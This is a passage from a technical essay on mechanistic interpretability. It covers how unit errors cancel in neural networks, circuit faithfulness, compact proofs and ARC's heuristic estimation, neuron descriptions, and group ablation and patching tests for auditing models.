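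In the extracted circuit, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table, according to the researchers' longer write-up. Four pushed the final answer towards "true" and four towards "false", and where they conflicted, the negative contributions cancelled the positive ones. The real network needs its second layer, because nothing computes the answer once that layer's only neuron is removed.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because one active feature writing to several layers adds less to the penalty than a separate active feature for each layer. In one common version, a feature that writes with equal strength to N layers adds √N to the penalty, whereas N separate features would add N. For four layers, the single feature adds 2 instead of 4.

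The evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The single-layer kind showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and reversing these features changed "sell" to "selling", with a similar effect in a made-up licence. The cross-layer kind had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. The researchers favour the explanation based on general features but accept that memorisation could be the right one.

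One proposal is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how the features were distributed across layers.

Replacement models also make mistakes of their own, and circuits often include these as error terms. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* gives the formula for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions:

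activation = sum of active features + error term

The error term is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. If the activation is 10 and the features give 7, the error term is 3. If the features give only 2, the error term is 8, and the total is still 10. A circuit that includes its error terms matches the original activations however bad the features are, so the match is no evidence for the features. Bushnaq and colleagues also have a remainder, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts, but they always treat it as unimportant, so the explanation has to work without it.

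### Scores above 1

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) also found circuits that outscore the full model, as Gao and Gao's largest circuit did. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight neurons fire in each MLP layer at a time. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's probability for the right word divided by the full model's.

With 20 neurons per circuit, eight of 16 prompts scored above 1. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gives "chase" a probability of 81.5%, while the circuit gives it about 91%, for a score of 1.112. The circuit finds the right word but overstates the model's confidence in it because, according to Korznikov and colleagues, the omitted neurons suppress the word on balance.

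The average score over the 16 prompts is 1.01, close to a perfect 1, partly because scores above and below 1 cancel. The average distance from 1 is 0.04. By the same measure, the six-part circuit for "her" would score 1.53. Reporting how far each circuit is from the model's output, in either direction, would be more informative than averaging the ratios.

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", a circuit of three neurons is enough to reach 96% of the full model's probability for "mirror". When those three are removed, the model still reaches 91%, so other neurons can support the same word.

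### Many circuits for one behaviour

With redundancy like this, there may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit one behaviour in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

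One study found 85 circuits that could each do the network's task perfectly with everything else removed. On average, it found 535.8 consistent ways to describe a circuit's neurons as logic gates. In a broader experiment, the median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. These counts are underestimates because the search for large circuits was incomplete. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

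Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped values between inputs and checked whether the network's output changed in the same way as the algorithm's. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, some for each. Two incompatible explanations can therefore both pass this kind of intervention test.

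These explanations may not all be equally good. The 85 circuits passed only the test of running alone, which the five-unit sum shows is weak, and many might fail if the omitted units were restored. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict the network's behaviour well enough for the purpose at hand. Drori's circuits did not meet even that standard, because they agreed on the sentences used for pruning but gave opposite answers when both names had the same gender.

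## Proving that a network works when its errors cancel

Drori's circuits gave right answers on the sentences used for pruning and wrong answers on others, and any test on a sample of inputs can miss such failures. A mathematical proof about the network's weights would cover every input. But a useful proof is hard to find when a network relies on cancellation.

Suppose that a hundred units each add an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to the right answer's lead. The total error can reach 10 in either direction if all the signs agree, but it is typically about 1 if the signs are independent, because the total then grows only with the square root of the number of units. A lead of 5 is then almost always safe, but someone who can't show why the errors cancel has to allow for a total of −10, and so can't prove that the answer is right. The gap widens with more units, and ten thousand of them have a typical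 total error of 10 and a worst case of 1,000.

Trying every input requires no understanding of the errors, but it is feasible only for tiny networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much a guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. On average, the models get 99.92% of inputs right.

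A proof here is a program that calculates a lower limit on a model's accuracy from its weights, together with a mathematical argument that the limit holds whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proofs, including one that runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the model picks the largest number over each smaller number separately, it also picks it over a mixture of them. The program therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), in their worst order. It counts a list as a failure whenever the model fails on one of the related simpler lists, even if the model gets the original list right.

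The other hundred proofs check parts of the network separately, which avoids going through every combination of three numbers. Wherever the explanation does not specify a part's value, the program uses the value that would most reduce the model's performance. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is stricter than adversarial ablation, which searches for harmful values and may miss the worst ones.

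| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Check parts of the network separately | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 0.675 |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses the head | 2 million | 0.610 |
| Use the cheapest limits for both | 2 million | 0.283 |

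Some variants guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.000003. The last three simplifications also save little arithmetic in a model this small. The program still has to multiply out the matrices that copy numbers to the output, because Gross and colleagues found no compact explanation of how those matrices work.

In an ordinary ablation, setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero raised average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so this part seems safe to ignore. But a proof still requires calculating how much it could lower accuracy.

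### How a proof loses track of cancellation

Checking parts separately takes little computation, but it can miss that their errors cancel. Suppose the right answer starts with a lead of 2, which two parts of the network then change. When the last number in the list is even, the first part adds 4 and the second subtracts 4. When it is odd, they do the reverse, so the lead is always 2. Taking the worst value of each part separately gives 2 − 4 − 4 = −6, which can't occur because the last number would have to be both even and odd.

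Gross and colleagues partly solve this with the mean+diff trick. Suppose the second part also varies by up to 0.5 with some other number in the list. The trick takes the second part's average for each last number and moves it to the first part, where the two cancel. The proof then has to assume the worst case only for the remaining variation of 0.5, so it guarantees a lead of 1.5. Without the trick, the proved accuracy in the table would drop from 0.702 to 0.349. The improvement comes from knowing which variable the two parts share.

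For some errors, nobody knows of any such pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple component, about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the product with this component barely reduces accuracy. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but it leaves a small error in each. In the real network, these errors hardly affect the product. But a proof that assumes they combine in the worst possible way gives a limit on the total error that is orders of magnitude too large to guarantee anything.

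Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors because the worst case grows with every multiplication and the errors look like noise. The researchers suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small in practice. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the obstacle.

Networks that correct errors should be easier to certify than networks whose errors cancel. A rounding layer like the one described earlier removes small errors whatever their signs, so a proof doesn't have to track them past that layer.

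The results also suggest a way to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern that the explanation assumes. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several interpretability methods and find compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

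### The limit for modular addition

The transformers that pick the largest number have no neurons, and neurons are harder to summarise than attention. Yip and colleagues tried to prove that the neurons in their modular addition network approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. They wanted a bound on the error that holds for every input and can be computed in time proportional to the number of weights.

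The integrated curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2x at a distance x from the point where it matches the curve. Yip and colleagues added up these maximum errors over all the rectangles, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. The table gives the resulting error bounds as shares of the integral's average size.

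| Frequency | Measured error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four limits are below 1, which Yip and colleagues take as evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the measured errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of the numerical integration, especially of the cancellation between crowded and sparse stretches of rectangles described earlier, which the limits leave out.

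The method also doesn't count the cancellation inside each rectangle, where a sloping curve lies above the top on one side and below it on the other. If the roughly 116 rectangles at frequency 12 were the same width and perfectly placed, a rough calculation puts the limit at about 0.20. Better knowledge of the spacing would therefore lower the limit but leave it several times too high.

### Presuming independence

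Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If they know nothing about how X and Y are related, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and they revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

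For the hundred errors, the rule sets the average product of every pair to zero, so the typical total is about 1. If someone then shows that each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the earlier formula for correlated errors raises the estimate to 3.3.

In the modular addition network, the presumption gives an estimate closer to the measured error than the proved limit is, but the estimate is still too high. At frequency 12, independent random phases would give an error of around a quarter, as estimated earlier, which is between the measured error and the proved limit. An argument that described how training has arranged the rectangles would lower the estimate.

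Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the rule's strengths and dangers. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and infinitely many overall. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the estimate fits the evidence well once known corrections raise it by about 30%. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is false because one of the two numbers is always even and 2 is the only even prime.

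The presumption gives both predictions a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

In one small logic circuit, the final gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating all the gates as independent gives a 30/64 (47%) probability that the final gate outputs 1. The true probability is 25%, because the two earlier gates share an input and usually agree.

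Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as not changing its estimate in response to irrelevant arguments, and know of no algorithm with all six. They deliberately do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. A valid argument can make the estimate worse, and someone who selects true arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed. For example, suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum of −1 if B and C are both −1.

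### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Revising the estimate helps only if large failures of the presumption have reasons that can be found. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output.

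About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros, and a random reversible circuit should send about a thousand of them to strings that also end in ten zeros. The probability that it sends none of them to such strings is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. According to the conjecture, any circuit that does send none has some structure that explains why. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts a short text of advice for every such circuit, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

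A trained network is a similar coincidence, since random weights almost never predict text well. If the principle holds for networks, there is an explanation for why a trained network's errors cancel. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), that explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so an algorithm, rather than a person, would have to use it. The conjecture is also unproved, and it would guarantee only that the advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

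### Estimating behaviour without sampling

*Competing with sampling* sets a more concrete goal. Given a network's weights and a suitable explanation, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time would. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term the group has not formally defined. Roughly, it means the algorithm must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

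For example, suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred inputs tried, so sampling would suggest an average of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic algorithm should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, until it receives an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This answer can make sense for an auditor who worries that a network behaves well only on the inputs people test, though it looks perverse if the aim is just a good guess.

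In 2025, the group had a method for several problems with random ingredients, such as finding the chance that a random point lies on the right side of many random planes, and had made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then gave a full method for networks of ordinary neurons with random weights. It estimates the average output of one particular network over random inputs without running the network.

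The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how groups of neurons depart from a joint Gaussian distribution. Stopping at the first order is close to assuming that the neurons are independent, and each further order adds dependencies between them. Wu and colleagues found that in wide networks with n neurons per layer, the squared error falls roughly as 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order included.

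For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method provably needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages over random weights. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

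The advantage over random sampling is greatest for rare events. With N random samples, one can't distinguish a probability well below 1/N from zero. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. Their relative error was below 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

Random weights are the most favourable case for presuming independence, because nothing has coordinated the neurons. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that particular high-order connections may matter a great deal in a trained network. The group hopes to supply these connections as advice, updated at every step of training, and expects this to be much harder than the random case. For the modular addition network, the advice would have to describe how the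 phases balance across all the neurons of a frequency, because the network's accuracy depends on that balance.

### When the presumption fails

Errors that are independent on ordinary inputs may all have the same sign on unusual ones. If an unfamiliar input shifts all hundred units by −0.1, the total error is −10, although the estimate for ordinary inputs was about 1. A worst-case proof would cover this case, but the heuristic estimate does not, because its uncertainty includes only chance variation.

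The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that an estimate of this kind could be terrible, but argues that when a presumption of independence fails, there is a better argument that explains the failure and can be given to the estimator. In the example, all hundred units might read the same earlier feature. An estimator given this information would track the feature and account for when it is active.

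The post also warns against judging safety by looking at single neurons, because each may be harmless while their interactions are not. It therefore recommends building estimates from simple terms that we have no reason to expect to be correlated, so that the pieces "can't conspire against you".

This answers the objection in principle, but an auditor needs the better argument before the unusual input arrives. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says that good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He puts the chance that the group achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

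Another gap is that someone could in theory scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of them would reveal more than the network's outputs do, so the group wants to record structure as training creates it. The estimator also needs a description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues used random numbers from a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of the text that people send to language models, let alone of the unusual cases.

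The most direct way to address the objection would be a method that detects when a network gets a good result for a different reason than usual. It would flag an input on which the errors didn't cancel as usual but the answer happened to be right. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection and has mostly set it aside for now, because nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

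## What explanations of single units miss, and how to test groups

An auditor of a large network often has a list of units with a short description of each, and is unlikely to have a proof or a reliable estimate of the network's behaviour. The list may mislead even if every description is true. A true description may not predict the output, a helpful unit may look harmful, an important one may look idle, and thousands of units may look relevant because nobody has noticed that their effects cancel.

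| Unit | What a single-unit explanation gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in the modular addition network | It promotes the number 4 on every input | Its strength, which changes with the sum and carries all the information about it |
| Arithmetic neuron for multiples of 8 | It promotes multiples of 8 | It usually ranks the wrong multiple first, and other neurons outweigh it |
| Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | It lowers the right name's logit | It lowers the model's loss on ordinary text |
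| The three name movers | Removing them costs 0.28 of 2.57 logits | Other heads make up for the loss |
| Units in Oskin's baseline model | 23,971 of them account for 90% of the movement in a typical logit | Nearly all of that movement cancels |
| The +6 in the five-unit sum | It supplies more than half of the answer, 10 | A −6 cancels it |

These mistakes need different remedies. For L10H7, a better description of the head, based on ordinary text as well as sentences about names, was enough. The descriptions of the name movers were already right, and only the removal test was misleading. In modular addition, no description of a single neuron would be enough, because the answer depends on how the phases are spread over the whole group. The arithmetic neurons are an intermediate case, because their labels help to predict which problems the model does worse on when a rule is removed, but not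 which answer it will give.

### How researchers describe neurons

Language models now write most descriptions of neurons in other language models. One model receives passages in which a neuron is highly active and writes a description, such as "references to Colorado". A second model receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activity on new text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) adds a loop that revises the description using the neuron's actual activations, which raised the scores in three open models.

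For image models, a common method picks a neuron's label from a fixed list. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the best label as the one most similar to the neuron's activations over a set of test images. The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. In one of their simulations, a concept appears in one image in 1,000, and the neuron fires on 5% of all images, including 90% of those with the concept. Neuron and label agree on 95.1% of images, barely more than the 95% agreement for a label of something that never appears. Only 1.8% of the images that make the neuron fire contain the concept.

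Yan and colleagues also prove limits on how far a score can be from its true value. With 10,000 images and 1,000 candidate labels, their limit for accuracy works out to 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The limit applies to how well a label matches what makes the neuron fire, not to the neuron's effect on the output.

What activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron adds to the model's prediction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the prediction in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an auditor who searched the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

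Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether a description can stand in for a neuron. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote the descriptions. A judge model that saw only a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Its token-by-token simulation of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

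Random text is an easy comparison because a neuron for Colorado rarely fires on it, so even a vague description such as "places in America" would do well. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures an effect on the model, but it concerns one neuron at a time, with all the others running normally. If simulations replaced hundreds of neurons at once, small errors of the same sign could add up to a large one.

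*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires two kinds of test. An explanation has to match each step of the network when given the network's own input to that step. It also has to match when each step receives the output of the explanation's previous step, so that errors can build up. A chain of ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs can be wrong on up to 10% of inputs, and a chain of a hundred can be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had checked their explanation of modular addition only one step at a time. They ran the chained tests on it and found evidence that it passes those too.

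### The return to neurons

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons don't mix unrelated concepts, although the theory of superposition suggests they do. If they did, single neurons would be a poor place to start an audit. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

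Many apparent mixtures developed through a series of related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as a single function, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers.

Shone and Dunlap support this view with evidence about what neurons output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The "John" neuron fits this result because it fires for unrelated reasons but adds the same thing each time.

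*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds evidence from circuits. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and they can need error terms, which neuron circuits don't. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from the activations before this mixing were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output.

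This is a strong case for starting with neurons. They are parts of the model itself, they need no extra training, and most seem to have a description that a person can understand.

### What a clean label leaves open

You can't tell from clean labels how the neurons' errors combine. In the modular addition networks that He and colleagues built by hand, every neuron was equally clean, yet the loss ranged from higher than guessing would give to almost zero.

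A neuron's label can even suggest the wrong sign for its effect. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons because they promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B, one of these neurons lowered the verdict's margin by 5.7 logits. The whole margin, summed over a true statement and its false partner, was 18.8 logits.

Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. The weak activations therefore matter little as a group, but some could still matter if their effects cancel. The subset tests for extracted circuits would show whether the model depends on this cancellation.

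The 200-neuron circuits raise the same question. The neurons outside the circuit may be inactive on this task, or they may cancel one another.

Larger models also have more neuron contributions to add up. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold.

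I wouldn't count this against clean labels, which help with groups in another way.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests redundancy. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could use their labels to choose which ones to remove together.

### Removing two units at once

The simplest group test removes two units separately and then together. If the cost of a removal is the fall in the right answer's lead, then

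interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing A − cost of removing B

| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for each other | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Opposing contributions | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps of one path | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Philosophers call the situation in the top row overdetermination. If two stones hit a window together and either alone would have broken it, removing just one would not have saved the window. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mueller (2024) on how single interventions miss components that matter, and gives the backup name movers as the standard example.

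Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement, while neurons in both halves of a motor area held the plan for it. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The researchers had to silence both halves to show that each could restore the other.

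The opposing pair has zero interaction because its contributions add. Signed accounting finds this pair but misses a dormant backup, which contributes almost nothing in the intact network, so an auditor needs to measure both signed contributions and interactions.

The measured interaction between two neurons also depends on the score. In the three-neuron network that adds 1 and 2, if the score is the lead of the right answer, 3, over one fixed rival, 2, removing the 40° neuron lowers the lead by 3.33 and removing the 100° neuron raises it by 1.26. Removing both lowers it by 2.07, the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is zero. If the score is instead the lead over whichever rival is strongest, the separate removals lower it by 3.33 and 3.66, but removing both still lowers it by only 2.07, so the interaction is −4.92. Removing both neurons does less damage than removing either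 one because each was cancelling the other's support for a wrong number.

In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with their values on prompts with unrelated names, which lowered the correct name's lead by about 4.7 logits. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the other 118 heads were reducing the lead by about 1 logit when the circuit's outputs were replaced. Measuring how the lead changes when only those 118 heads are replaced would show whether they also reduce it in the intact model, and so simply oppose the circuit, or whether their effect depends on an interaction with it.

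### Searching again after the first removal

Testing pairs is not enough when any one of three units can perform the same function, because removing two leaves the third. The computation needed grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this work by starting from a set of units the auditor already knows. It measures how much removing each remaining head changes the output probabilities, with and without the known set in place, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. Suppose A, B and C can each supply 3 logits, and any one of them is enough. Removing C loses nothing while A and B are present, but loses 3 logits once they are gone. The change in C's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the known set, whether in pairs or larger groups, so the auditor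 doesn't have to measure each interaction separately.

Gong, Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on the three name movers and their eight documented backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 76%, because that ranking also includes heads that were important all along. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was not just responding to damage in general. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the original 94% to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

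The method is less reliable for other mechanisms. Gong and colleagues compared the method's rankings with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, in twelve tests on four kinds of circuit. The two agreed better than chance in eleven of the twelve, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

An increase in a head's effect after a removal also doesn't prove that the head was dormant, because the effects of some counterweights grow just as a backup's does. Other counterweights stop acting when the signal disappears, so their effect shrinks and the method ranks them low.

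Some searches find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models represent whether something is alive, removed that circuit, and repeated the search on what was left. It found no compact replacement with meaningful faithfulness in any of the models. This is evidence against a strong backup, but many weak units could still share the work, and a backup might need some of the removed connections.

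### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers usually start with a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, for example one with different names. In noising, they run the clean prompt but give one unit its activation from the corrupted run, and denoising is the reverse.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two units has its clean value, as in a logical OR. Noising one unit changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising one unit restores the output completely. If the output needs both units, as in a logical AND, noising either unit changes the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes 2025 work by Chen and colleagues that combines the two directions to recover OR-like paths that standard circuit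 searches miss.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the exact relation:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction here is between the unit and the rest of the model. It equals the output with both clean, minus the output with only the unit clean, minus the output with only the rest clean, plus the output with neither clean. For the OR this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. (The signs are the reverse of those for the costs above.)

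In the indirect-object circuit, the more common method, noising, misses the backup heads because of negative interactions. Denoising also misses some heads. It gives scores near zero to those that detect repeated names, which matter only when other heads are active. It is more useful to run both methods and treat a large gap between a unit's two scores as a sign that the unit has to be tested with others.

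*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that in idealised pairs of units, the type of connection between the two, such as softmax or normalisation, determines which interactions single-unit patching can't detect.

### New inputs and fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence on whether cancellation survives new inputs, but the patching results suggest that it may not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of the change in the unit's output, the change in everything that bypasses the unit, and a measure of how sharply the later layers curve. Prompts that differ only slightly therefore tend to give small interactions.

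The measurements follow this pattern. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where one word changes from singular to plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On indirect objects, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. The 200-neuron circuits come from the same subject-verb benchmark, which may be an unusually easy case for single-unit explanations.

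Networks built for testing can also be too easy. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found that in 99 of them, no unit had a measurable interaction with the rest of the network.

An auditor could test cancellation by asking each question in many wordings that share the same right answer. Variation in a unit's contribution to the right answer's lead is then mostly error. Dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the units' separate variances gives 0 if the errors cancel completely, 1 if they are independent, and more than 1 if they tend to rise and fall together. A ratio that is low on familiar wordings and high on unfamiliar ones would show that the cancellation had failed. A shift common to all the unfamiliar wordings wouldn't affect the ratio, so the auditor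 would also have to compare the average lead between the two sets.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but neuron labels from the original model may remain useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. It finds that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, and that neurons can help an auditor detect hidden behaviours that fine-tuning has added.

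The balance between units can change even if their labels don't. In Oskin's baseline model, about 21 logits of support and 20 of opposition leave a net of 1 logit. If fine-tuning weakened every opposing unit by 5%, the net would double, although each unit would still promote the same tokens. If the support and opposition were spread evenly over 24,000 units, independent changes of 5% would typically shift the net by only about 0.01 logits. The size of the shift depends on whether fine-tuning changes many units in the same direction, which comparing labels can't show.

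Unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to forget dangerous knowledge, would be a good test case. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If some neurons suppress an answer that the rest of the network still supports, the model will seem to have lost the knowledge when asked ordinary questions. Weakening those neurons gradually would show how much suppression the model can lose before the answer returns.
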